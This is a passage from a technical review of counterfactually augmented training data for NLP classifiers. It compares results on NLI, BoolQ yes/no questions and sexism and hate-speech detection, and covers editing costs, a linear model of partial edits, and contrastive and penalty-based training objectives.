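Huang and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of harder examples. The NLI Stress Tests have six categories, including negation, antonyms, numerical reasoning and misspellings. The diagnostic set from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, has four broad categories, including logic and world knowledge. In most categories, the augmented data and the same amount of ordinary data gave similar results. The exception was the negation test, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. On this test, models trained on augmented data did worse than both those trained on ordinary pairs and those trained only on the seeds. Huang and colleagues speculate that the revisions strengthened a link between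 negation and contradiction that the seeds already contained.

The 6,664 added pairs made the models worse on this test. The choice of baseline cannot explain this result, because the augmented training set contains every seed.

Qiu and colleagues later repeated the size-matched comparison on the same NLI data, averaging seven runs. Their figures, in percent correct, show how large the differences are:

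| Test | BERT, ordinary | BERT, augmented | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 | 73.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| MultiNLI (average of its two halves) | 58.4 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Misspellings | 53.6 | 54.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| "And true is true" appended | 50.8 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| "And false is not true" appended | 41.0 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 45.8 |

On MultiNLI, augmentation raised BERT's score by about a point and made almost no difference to RoBERTa's. The last two rows separate the effect of negation from that of an odd ending. The augmented models scored higher with "and true is true" and lower with "and false is not true", so the problem was specific to negation. The gap between the two tests grew from 9–10 points to 19 for both BERT and RoBERTa.

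Part of the problem may be how the models train on the data. In ordinary fine-tuning, a seed and its revisions usually end up in different batches, the small groups of examples that a model processes between updates to its weights. Qiu and colleagues put them in the same batch, which raised RoBERTa's score on the negation test from 45.8% to 54.4% without changing the data. But the same method added less than a point for BERT and two other models.

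Their full method also adds a contrastive loss, a training penalty that pushes the model to represent examples with the same label similarly and examples with different labels differently. The loss compares each pair with its own revisions, which differ from it by a few words, and with unrelated pairs in the batch, which differ in almost everything. This is meant to stop the model from concentrating on the edited words. With this method, RoBERTa reached 72.0% on MultiNLI and 55.2% on the negation test, beating its results with ordinary data on both. BERT reached 61.4% and 39.2%, and its negation score was still slightly below the ordinary-data baseline.

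### Fewer new phrases

Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions helped on MultiNLI simply because they added variety. They counted the distinct sequences of words in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 1,700 seeds | 8,300 augmented pairs | 8,300 ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 3,500 | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| Two words | 13,000 | 21,600 | 30,400 |
| Three words | 19,900 | 36,300 | 52,300 |
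| Four words | 21,500 | 42,500 | 60,200 |

The augmented set has five times as many pairs as the seed set but only about twice as many distinct four-word sequences, because each revision repeats most of its seed. It has about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

Variety can explain why the augmented set beats the seeds, but it is a weaker explanation for the tie with the ordinary set, which is considerably more varied. The edits may teach something useful that roughly makes up for the lost variety, or more phrases may not help much with MultiNLI beyond a certain point. Three training sets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

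### Why HANS could not settle it

HANS seems the obvious test of whether augmentation weakens the word-overlap shortcut. Huang and colleagues tried it but left out the detailed results because their models consistently scored below 3%. This figure must refer to the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, since a model that always follows the shortcut scores about 50% overall.

Scores this close to zero can't be used to rank the training sets, because accuracy depends only on which label a model assigns the highest probability. Suppose augmentation lowered the average probability that models assign to "entailment" on these pairs from 99% to 60%. That would be a large improvement, but accuracy would still be zero if the probability stayed above 50% on every pair.

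Small differences above zero are also hard to interpret, because the right answers may come from a few sentence patterns. In the tests by McCoy and colleagues, BERT got 39% right on one pattern with a conjunction, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. The shortcut fails on 15 patterns, each with the same number of pairs, so a model that got 30% of one pattern right and none of the other 14 would score 2%.

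The low scores do show that RoBERTa still relied on overlap after training on each of the three sets. That isn't very surprising for the augmented set. Kaushik and colleagues list 14 common patterns among the NLI edits, such as changing a number or replacing one object with another, and none of them involves reordering the same words.

### Clusters of yes/no questions

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different task, answering yes/no questions about passages from the BoolQ dataset. Workers edited each question to reverse its answer, adding or removing at most four terms. For example, a worker changed "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) to "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?" (yes).

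Khashabi and colleagues asked the workers to write several edits of each question, and to continue until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the right answer, though it didn't have to get the answer wrong. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers discarded any that were ambiguous or that the passage didn't answer. The final dataset had 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each containing a seed question and its edits. About 9,700 of the questions were for training.

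RoBERTa-large was tested on BoolQ itself, on these edited questions and on two independent sets. One was the contrast set that Gardner and colleagues had written for BoolQ, with 339 questions by experts. The other was 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset that draws on other kinds of text. The accuracies after training on each full dataset were:

| Test | Trained on BoolQ | Trained on clusters | Trained on both | People |
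|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| Crowdworkers' edits | 68.7 | 78.4 | 81.1 | 89.4 |
| Experts' edits | 71.1 | 69.3 | 76.4 | – |
| MultiRC | 70.3 | 76.5 | 78.8 | about 83 |

The fall from 86.1% to 68.7% on the crowdworkers' edits overstates the weakness of ordinary training, because workers were looking for questions that were difficult for RoBERTa. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because they worried that seeing a model's answers would bias a test towards that model's quirks. The weakness is still real, since the BoolQ-trained model got only 71.1% of their questions right.

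Adding the clusters to the BoolQ training data raised accuracy by 5.3 points on the experts' edits and 8.5 points on MultiRC, and lowered it by 0.6 points on BoolQ. Training on the clusters alone did not improve accuracy on the experts' edits. The combined training set is much larger than either part, so these figures don't show whether adding the same number of new questions would have worked as well.

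### What a fixed budget buys

Khashabi and colleagues address this with a budget. Writing a new question costs 1 unit and editing an existing one costs *r* units, where *r* is the cost ratio. A cluster of *c* questions contains one new question and *c* − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. If all clusters are the same size, a budget *b* and the number of clusters *C* are related by:

*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

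With a budget of 1,500 units and clusters of four, it buys these numbers of complete clusters and questions:

| Cost ratio *r* | Cost of a cluster | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 535 | 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 753 | 3,012 |

Without edits, the same budget buys 1,500 questions, each about a different thing. At a ratio of 0.6, the developer gets 43% more questions but from only about a third as many seeds. At 0.33, the developer gets twice as many questions from half as many seeds.

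At *r* = 0.6, Khashabi and colleagues report that the clusters improved results by 9% on the experts' edits and 4.5% on MultiRC, with BoolQ accuracy unchanged. The caption to their graph gives a lower figure of 3–5%. At *r* = 0.33, they report gains of about 10% and 5%. These are averages over five random samples of training data, but the test sets are small. If the gains are in percentage points, 9% on the experts' edits is about 31 questions and 4.5% on MultiRC is about 12.

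At *r* = 1 the advantage disappears. In a separate experiment with 3,700 training questions, the researchers compared independent questions with clusters of up to four. Cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests. They describe the clusters as "competitive" at this price, which fits these results.

At the opposite extreme, *r* = 0, edits are free. The researchers started with 1,000 seed questions and added up to three edits of each, bringing the total to as many as 4,000 questions. Accuracy rose steadily as they added edits.

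### Added to the seeds or in place of new examples

Huang and colleagues conclude that augmentation gives "no advantage", while Khashabi and colleagues recommend it, but their results differ less than their conclusions. In both experiments, adding edits to a fixed set of seeds improved accuracy on text from another source, but replacing new examples with an equal number of edits made little difference. The gains that Khashabi and colleagues report at *r* = 0.6 come from comparing 2,140 questions with 1,500.

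A developer who has a small number of real examples and no way to get more should probably edit them. Khashabi and colleagues give the examples of a language with few resources and a product with little user data. A developer who can collect more examples for the same price as editing has much less reason to edit, at least if the goal is accuracy on ordinary text.

This doesn't remove all of the disagreement. On the negation test, the edits hurt performance even when added to the seeds. On the revised SNLI premises, training on the edits beat training on an equal number of new pairs by 20 points. The results also differ on expert-written tests. The edits in Khashabi and colleagues' contrast set often reverse the answer, as the training edits do, while the phrase added in the negation test never does. A model that has learned to respond to small changes could therefore do better on the contrast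 set and worse on the negation test.

### Whether editing is cheaper

Whether edited questions save money depends on *r*, and the evidence for a low value is thin. Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents for each question in their clusters. They didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost, so they assumed that a typical writing task "might cost" 60 cents, which gives *r* = 0.33. If writing a question cost 33 cents, *r* would be 0.6, and if it cost 20 cents, the two methods would cost the same.

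Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured annotation time directly. They had 19 professional annotators create NLI pairs in five ways, collecting 8,500 pairs with each. In the standard method, annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, one for each label. In two of the alternatives, they could edit a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia already in the boxes. The researchers expected this to be faster, but all five methods took between three and four minutes per premise. Huang and colleagues cite this result when they conclude that there is "no obvious value" in paying crowdworkers to edit training examples under current methods.

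The comparison isn't exact, because Bowman and colleagues' annotators started from an unlabelled sentence that they could delete, whereas CAD editors change the label of a finished example. Bowman's annotators also had to read a new premise each time, as they would when writing from scratch. An editor of BoolQ questions reads a whole passage once and then writes several questions about it, so editing can save more time. *r* could reasonably be near 1 for single sentences and lower for long passages.

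For the NLI revisions, the ratio may even have been above 1. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes for each revised sentence. Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three new pairs in that time or less, so each pair took a little over a minute at most. Some of this difference could be because Kaushik and colleagues used crowdworkers, while Bowman and colleagues used professionals who received regular feedback. Kaushik and colleagues also paid 15 cents for each label check, whereas Bowman and colleagues did no second round of checking.

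Bowman and colleagues also found that editing removed cues without producing better training data. RoBERTa, trained and tested on hypotheses alone, got 57.9% right with the standard data and 40.4% with the edited-premise data. The link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. In the standard data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions, but in the edited-premise data no negation word was among the four strongest cues.

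But a RoBERTa model trained on both sentences of the edited-premise pairs scored 79.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 81.5% for the standard data. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset before fine-tuning it again on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of harder language-understanding tests. The average score was 72.2 after the standard data, 69.6 after the edited premises and 67.3 without this first round of fine-tuning. XLNet, a different pretrained model, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Bowman and colleagues think writing freely leads to more creative examples and the cues are a "tolerable side-effect".

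Some researchers generate revisions automatically to avoid the cost of human editing. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning* (2024) does this for NLI and reports higher accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' revised pairs than other methods for training robust classifiers achieve.

The price of a new pair also matters less to anyone working with SNLI, because the dataset already has about 570,000 pairs. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs came within three points of the augmented model on revised pairs and beat it by 17 points on original ones. The practical choice is whether to add 6,664 revisions to all of that data. Kaushik and colleagues ran the equivalent test for film reviews, but neither they nor Huang and colleagues ran it for NLI.

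## One kind of edit does not teach the others

Joshi and He argue that counterfactual edits did so little for accuracy on MultiNLI because editors usually change only one of several things that determine the label. In their example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can turn that into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it. The model may then miss contradictions that depend on a number, which a model trained on ordinary pairs might have caught.

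### Editing part of the signal

The argument extends the earlier two-feature model to any number of features. Each feature equals the label *y* times a fixed mean, plus independent noise of variance 1. The list of means is *μ*, and the sum of their squares, |*μ*|², measures how strongly the features together indicate the label. In Joshi and He's example, the squared means of the robust features sum to 1, and so do those of the shortcuts.

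Least-squares regression finds the weights *w* that solve Cov(*x*, *x*)*w* = Cov(*x*, *y*). Here Cov(*x*, *y*) = *μ* and Cov(*x*, *x*) = *I* + *μμ*ᵀ, where *I* comes from the features' independent noise and *μμ*ᵀ from their shared dependence on the label, so *w* = *μ*/(1 + |*μ*|²). With both groups present, |*μ*|² = 2, and every feature gets a weight of one third of its mean, as in the two-feature case. The ideal predictor gives the shortcuts zero weight and each robust feature a weight of half its mean.

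An edit is a vector added to an example. The best edit subtracts twice *y* times the mean from every robust feature, which moves those features to the average of the opposite class, and leaves the shortcuts unchanged. The label also flips. In the combined set of originals and edited copies, the shortcuts have zero covariance with the label and with the robust features. The regression therefore splits into two separate problems, and its solution is the ideal predictor.

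Suppose the edits change only some of the robust features, and these make up a share *a* of the total strength of 1. The other robust features stay the same when the label flips, just as the shortcuts do. The training data no longer distinguishes them from shortcuts, so they also get a weight of zero. The model uses only the edited features, each weighted at its mean divided by 1 + *a*.

### The break-even point

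Depending on *a*, this can be worse than not editing at all. Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal predictor's, on test data where the shortcuts are pure noise. Without augmentation, the error is 1/6.

For partial edits, the average square of the ideal output is 1/2, the average square of the model's output is *a*/(1 + *a*), and the average product of the two outputs is also *a*/(1 + *a*). The error is therefore:

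1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − 2*a*/(1 + *a*) = 1/2 − *a*/(1 + *a*)

This equals 1/6 when *a* = 0.5, so edits that cover less than half of the robust signal do more harm than good. The paper gives a higher threshold, about 0.767, because its proof mistakenly sets the covariance between edited and unedited robust features to zero in the test data, although both follow the label there. That makes the average product *a*/2 instead of *a*/(1 + *a*). The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction.

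Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse nearly the same model with a different kind of linear classifier. They measure the angle between each classifier's weights and the ideal weights. In their formulas, the break-even point is also one half when the shortcuts are as strong as the robust features. The edits have to cover more when the shortcuts are weaker, and the break-even point rises to 0.8 when the shortcuts are a quarter as strong as the robust features.

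The same model also gives the share of examples that each predictor would classify correctly:

| Training data | Error | Shortcut still holds | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.167 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edits cover 0.3 of the robust signal | 0.269 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Edits cover 0.8 | 0.056 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Edits cover everything | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

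Edits that cover only 30% of the signal help a lot when the shortcut reverses, but they hurt a lot when it still holds. This fits much of the NLI evidence. CAD helped most on SNLI's revised premises, where the shortcuts lead to wrong answers, and did not help on MultiNLI, where many of them still work.

Fan and colleagues use the idea to explain why film reviews gave better results than NLI. They argue that sentiment depends on relatively few features, so editors cover most of them, while inference depends on many. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has counted the features in either task.

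### Six kinds of edit

Real text doesn't come divided into robust features, so Joshi and He sorted the existing edits by their form. They used the SNLI revisions from Kaushik and colleagues and the BoolQ question clusters from Khashabi and colleagues. The counts below include both seeds and revisions:

| Kind of edit | What changes | SNLI examples | BoolQ examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A negation word | 200 | 683 |
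| Quantity | A number or quantity word | 344 | 414 |
| Word replacement | A few words, each replaced by the same part of speech | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insertion | Words or short phrases added | 1,462 | 536 |
| Deletion | Words or short phrases removed | 562 | 44 |
| Phrase replacement | A short phrase, with the rest of the sentence structure intact | 2,760 | 1,866 |

The SNLI edits are lopsided. Phrase replacements make up 40% of the examples and negations only 3%.

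For SNLI, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 700 seeds and 700 revisions of a single kind, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Only the three largest kinds had enough examples for training. These are the average accuracies over five runs, with the aligned tests in bold:

| Training data | Word repl. | Insertion | Phrase repl. | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
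| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | **79.7** | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | **79.3** | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | **75.3** | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points, but lowered it by 7 points on word replacements and by 14 on negation edits, although the negation test has only 80 examples. Models trained on word replacements did worse than models trained on ordinary data in all five tests of other kinds of edit.

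Training on one kind of edit sometimes helped with another. Training on insertions helped with deletions, probably because a deletion is an insertion with the seed and the revision swapped. Training on phrase replacements worked better than training on ordinary data on three unaligned tests. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, since replacing a phrase can include replacing a word. Oddly, training on phrase replacements didn't help on its own aligned test.

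Insertions may do the most damage because they introduce their own shortcut. Adding a detail to an entailed hypothesis, as in "The tall man is digging the ground", usually makes it neutral. SNLI already has this pattern. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 587 neutral hypotheses containing "tall human" and almost none with any other label. A model trained mostly on insertions could learn that extra detail means "neutral", which doesn't help when an edit replaces one verb with another.

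A similar problem appears outside CAD when developers train models on test suites that check one language skill at a time. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) reports large gains on the skills included in training, but accuracy on other skills and on ordinary data can fall.

### How well the result holds up

The SNLI comparison depends heavily on which 1,400 pairs the model was trained on. The five runs in the table differ only in their random initialisation. In an appendix, Joshi and He also drew five different samples of the data and averaged over those. On the insertion test, models trained on ordinary pairs then scored 71.4% instead of 74.9%, and models trained on word replacements scored 74.0% instead of 68.6%, which put word replacements ahead. Training on word replacements or phrase replacements now beat training on ordinary data on every unaligned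 test. Only training on insertions still did worse than ordinary data, on four of its five unaligned tests.

The harm also mostly disappears when the training set includes more unedited examples. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, including 700 edits of one kind, the largest loss on any unaligned test was 1.5 points, or about one example in the small negation test. The gains on aligned tests also shrank, to between 1 and 4 points. Joshi and He suggest that the unedited examples keep the model from overfitting to one kind of edit. Most developers would be adding a few edits to a larger dataset, so the losses in the main SNLI table are closer to a worst case.

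On BoolQ, transfer was the rule. Training on edits alone did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He kept 9,427 training questions and replaced 683 of them with edits of one kind:

| Training data | Word repl. | Negation | Phrase repl. | Quantity | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 65.8 | 62.6 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| Word replacements | **77.4** | 64.3 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
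| Negations | 63.2 | **72.9** | 66.7 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 72.3 | 64.9 | **75.6** | 70.0 | 64.9 |

The edits improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 unaligned comparisons. In the other two, both of which involved training on negations, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. Training on word replacements led to higher accuracy on the phrase-replacement test than training on phrase replacements did.

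Part of this transfer may come from how Khashabi and colleagues collected the questions. Workers aimed all their edits at the weaknesses of one RoBERTa model, so edits of every kind may share whatever made that model fail. Training on one kind could then help with the others.

The edit categories are also a rough stand-in for robust features. Changing "eating" to "drinking" and changing "children" to "dogs" are both word replacements but alter different facts, while an insertion and a word replacement can alter the same fact. A model could therefore do well on an aligned test even if the training edits don't cover the relevant features, or do well on an unaligned test because they do. The experiments show that the kind of edit can matter, mainly for insertions in SNLI and negations in BoolQ, but they don't measure the share *a* in the linear model.

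### More kinds of edit, more data and a better model

A wider range of edits should help if narrow edits are the problem. Joshi and He started with a training set of 700 seeds and 700 insertions, then added one kind of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the number of kinds increased, and with all kinds included it was higher than after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. Because the size was fixed, this is good evidence that variety helps. But the first set's edits were all insertions, the kind that transferred worst, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer of them.

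Qiu and colleagues also report a benefit from variety, using T5, another pretrained model from Google. T5 scored 66.4% on MultiNLI when trained with one revision per seed and 71.4% when trained with all four. But the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, so variety and size increased together. T5 trained on 20,000 ordinary pairs scored 70.6%.

Collecting more edits does not necessarily add more kinds of edit. When Joshi and He increased the amount of NLI data, CAD beat the same number of ordinary pairs on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. After that, its accuracy levelled off while the baseline kept improving. They suggest that new seeds keep adding new robust features, whereas editors keep making the same few changes. For yes/no questions, tested on MultiRC, CAD matched ordinary questions at around 1,000 examples, but its accuracy fell as they added more. They suspect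 this is overfitting to BoolQ's few kinds of edit.

CAD also helped less with a better pretrained model. On MultiNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Joshi and He argue that RoBERTa can already learn robust features from the few ordinary examples that contain them, so it has less to gain from edits. This is weak evidence of a trend, though, because it covers only two models, BERT's gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and Qiu and colleagues found almost no loss for RoBERTa in their own comparison.

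### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

The linear model cannot explain why models trained on augmented data did worse on the negation stress test. In the linear model, even an incomplete edit to a robust feature reduces the weight on the shortcuts to zero, and edits help most when a shortcut is reversed. The edits must therefore have had an effect that the linear model's assumptions rule out.

Joshi and He found the cause by counting the labels of examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis. Most of these examples are contradictions in the SNLI seeds, and an even larger share are in the revisions. Rewritten premises cannot have caused the increase, because they pair the same hypothesis with other labels. It probably came from workers who had to write a contradicting hypothesis and, like SNLI's original annotators, often just negated something. This supports Huang and colleagues' guess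 that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

The effect on accuracy was about 8 points on each of two tests:

| Test | Ordinary pairs | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| "And false is not true" appended | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| MultiNLI pairs with a negation that are not contradictions | 63.3 | 55.7 |

The MultiNLI pairs are the more convincing test because people wrote them as normal sentences, without the odd ending. Most of these figures had standard deviations of around 4 points across the five runs, but Qiu and colleagues found a loss of similar size on the stress test.

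The edits skewed word overlap in the same way. Among pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, entailment was more common in the revisions than in the seeds. It is unclear how this skew affected accuracy, because RoBERTa scored below 10% on the non-entailment examples in HANS after both kinds of training.

Balancing the labels would not fully solve the problem for word overlap. In their later paper, Joshi and colleagues selected MultiNLI pairs so that overlap no longer predicted the label. RoBERTa-large trained only on the high-overlap pairs still did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. A model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week" to judge a high-overlap pair, but it may need to know that northern Canada is cold to judge a low-overlap one. When Joshi and colleagues ran the same test with an irrelevant feature,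 "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy barely differed between pairs with and without it. So removing the correlation is enough when a feature has no bearing on the label, but when the feature does matter, the model also needs examples of the different ways it combines with the rest of the sentence.

### Changing the training objective

To fix this, Joshi and He suggest either more varied edits or a training method that limits how much the model relies on the edited words. Several groups have tried the second approach.

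Fan and colleagues call the problem "myopia". They observe that a predictor trained on ordinary data learns all the robust features plus the shortcuts, while one trained on CAD learns only the edited features. In the linear model, a mixture of the two predictors is better than either. With *a* = 0.3 and shortcuts that are pure noise, the best mixture gets 78% right, compared with 76% for the predictor trained on ordinary data and 71% for the one trained on CAD.

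Their method for neural networks adds two penalties. The first treats the originals and the revisions as separate datasets, and grows if rescaling the model's outputs would reduce its errors on either. This favours features that work equally well in both. The second penalises differences between an original and its revision in the parts of their internal representations that don't affect the predicted label. For models trained on the human revisions, the penalties raised accuracy on MultiNLI from 63.5% to 64.7% with BERT and from 71.0% to 72.7% with RoBERTa.

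Fan and colleagues also looked at errors made without the penalties. On short film reviews, RoBERTa trained on CAD tended to misjudge sentences whose meaning depends on their structure. One example begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on ordinary reviews classified it as positive with 99% confidence, while the CAD model narrowly classified it as negative. These errors are what we would expect from the incomplete-edit argument, because editors mostly replace words and leave the structure alone. However, the evidence is five sentences that the researchers selected.

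An earlier method does nearly the opposite. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses the difference between a seed and its revision to guide how the model behaves between them. A model's gradient shows which small change to the input would alter its output most. The penalty is one minus the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the vector from the seed to the revision, so it is zero when the two point the same way. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, so the penalty would push all the weight onto the edited features, which is the outcome Joshi and He warn about.

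The penalty still seemed to help. With a simple classifier, adding edits lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the penalty raised it to 46.8%. But when Teney and colleagues paired examples at random instead of matching seeds with their revisions, accuracy still reached 45.7%, so most of the recovery on NLI did not depend on the counterfactual pairs. On film reviews, however, random pairs made the classifier useless.

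Qiu and colleagues ran both of these methods alongside their own contrastive method. They also tried a contrastive loss without any counterfactual edits, using ordinary SNLI pairs and machine-made paraphrases of them. All the training sets were the same size:

| Training | BERT, MultiNLI | BERT, negation test | RoBERTa, MultiNLI | RoBERTa, negation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 58.4 | 41.0 | 70.8 | 52.5 |
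| Ordinary pairs and paraphrases, contrastive loss | 58.2 | 43.1 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| CAD, standard training | 59.7 | 35.4 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CAD, Teney and colleagues | 61.2 | 33.8 | 71.4 | 51.4 |
| CAD, Fan and colleagues | 60.1 | 42.4 | 70.8 | 51.7 |
| CAD, Qiu and colleagues | 61.4 | 39.2 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

Fan and colleagues' penalties undo nearly all the damage on the negation test, but their gain on MultiNLI is under half a point here, well below what they reported. Qiu and colleagues' method does best on MultiNLI. For RoBERTa, though, it is only half a point ahead of contrastive training on data with no counterfactual edits, and it is slightly behind on the negation test. Scores on that test vary by several points between runs, so the safest conclusion is that a better objective can repair the harm from CAD. There is less evidence that it makes the edits worth using for a model like RoBERTa.

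*SALAD* (2025) suggests the same. In it, Bae, Kim and colleagues train RoBERTa-large on groups of three: an original, a copy with some unimportant words blanked out, and a label-flipped edit written by GPT-4o-mini. The training objective pulls the blanked copy towards the original and pushes the flipped edit away. They choose which words to blank out by deleting one part of speech at a time and checking which deletions hardly affect accuracy.

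Accuracy on the harder MultiNLI pairs, which a classifier can't label from the hypothesis alone, was 73.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.6% with the human revisions and 74.5% with the full method. With the machine-written edits but neither the blanked copies nor the new objective, it was 68.8%. Adding the blanked copies and the objective thus turned a 4.8-point loss relative to ordinary fine-tuning into a 0.9-point gain.

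Román Jaimes instead edits only the premise. The method finds two-word phrases that strongly predict a label in SNLI, such as "nobody is", and has a language model rewrite the premise so that the label changes. Because the hypothesis stays fixed, the method cannot make the kind of edit that seems to have strengthened the negation shortcut.

Fine-tuning on these pairs alone raised the consistency of ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, redrawn for each pass through the data, gave the same consistency and kept ordinary accuracy at 88.4%. This agrees with Joshi and He's finding that ordinary examples limit the harm from narrow edits. However, the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so the consistency score comes from an aligned test. Román Jaimes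 did not test the model on MultiNLI, the negation stress test or any other kind of edit.

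## Sexism and hate speech

People often disagree about whether a post is sexist or hateful, whereas they rarely disagree about whether a film review is positive. Both tasks also have an obvious cue, a word for a group of people. Hate speech usually refers to a group, but so do many harmless posts, so the cue is imperfect in much the same way as "not" is in NLI.

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) compared three tasks:

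| Task | Original training texts | Edits | Editors | Out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1,707 | 1,707 | Crowdworkers | 2,104 tweets |
| Sexism | 2,854 | 912 | Crowdworkers | 3,436 social-media posts |
| Hate speech | 12,291 | 10,948 | Experts | 3,000 tweets |

The sentiment data are Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. The sexism data come from *Call me sexist, but* (2020) and include statements from psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes. Crowdworkers edited sexist texts to make them non-sexist, but not the reverse. The hate-speech data come from *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which combined a search for text that was difficult for existing classifiers with edits that flipped labels in both directions between hateful and non-hateful.

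Sen and colleagues replaced some original examples with edited ones instead of adding the edits, so each augmented model had a baseline trained on the same amount of data. Edits made up half of the training data for sentiment and hate speech, and a quarter for sexism. The classifiers were BERT and logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight.

The scores below are macro F1. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the texts given that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the texts that deserve the label get it). Macro F1 averages the two classes. The first figure in each cell is for the augmented model and the second is for its baseline:

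| Task | BERT, same source | BERT, other source | Logistic regression, same source | Logistic regression, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.58 |
| Sexism | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Hate speech | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.57 / 0.49 |

The edits lowered every score on text from the training source and raised every score on other text. BERT gained 10 points on sexism but only 2 or 3 on the other two tasks. Some of the remaining errors may occur because the people who labelled the outside posts defined hate speech or sexism differently from those who labelled the training data, rather than because the models misread the posts.

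Sen and colleagues also replaced words in the test texts with synonyms, which shouldn't change the label. They conclude that this hurt the augmented models no more than the baselines. That is true for sentiment and sexism, where the augmented BERT lost 4 points and the baseline lost 6. On hate speech, though, the augmented BERT fell from 0.93 to 0.85, while the baseline fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

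### Editing the concept or something else

Sen and colleagues call an edit "construct-driven" if it acts directly on the concept the classifier is meant to detect. For sexism, this means changing a gender word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". A "construct-agnostic" edit uses a general device such as negation. For example, deleting "not" from the same sentence would make it harmless but keep the word "females".

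The edits were sorted automatically with word lists, and 89 of 100 checked pairs were sorted correctly. By this count, 98% of the sentiment edits changed an emotive word and 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word, but only 23% of the hate-speech edits changed an identity term. The categories are somewhat arbitrary for hate speech. Changing "hate" to "adore" counts as construct-agnostic because it leaves the identity term unchanged, even though hostility is as much a part of hate speech as its target is.

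To compare construct-driven and construct-agnostic edits, the group trained BERT on data in which edits made up 10% to 20% of the examples. They left out sentiment because it had almost no construct-agnostic edits. For sexism, construct-driven edits led to the best out-of-domain scores, especially at the higher proportions. For hate speech, an equal mix of both kinds did best, which fits Joshi and He's finding that variety helps.

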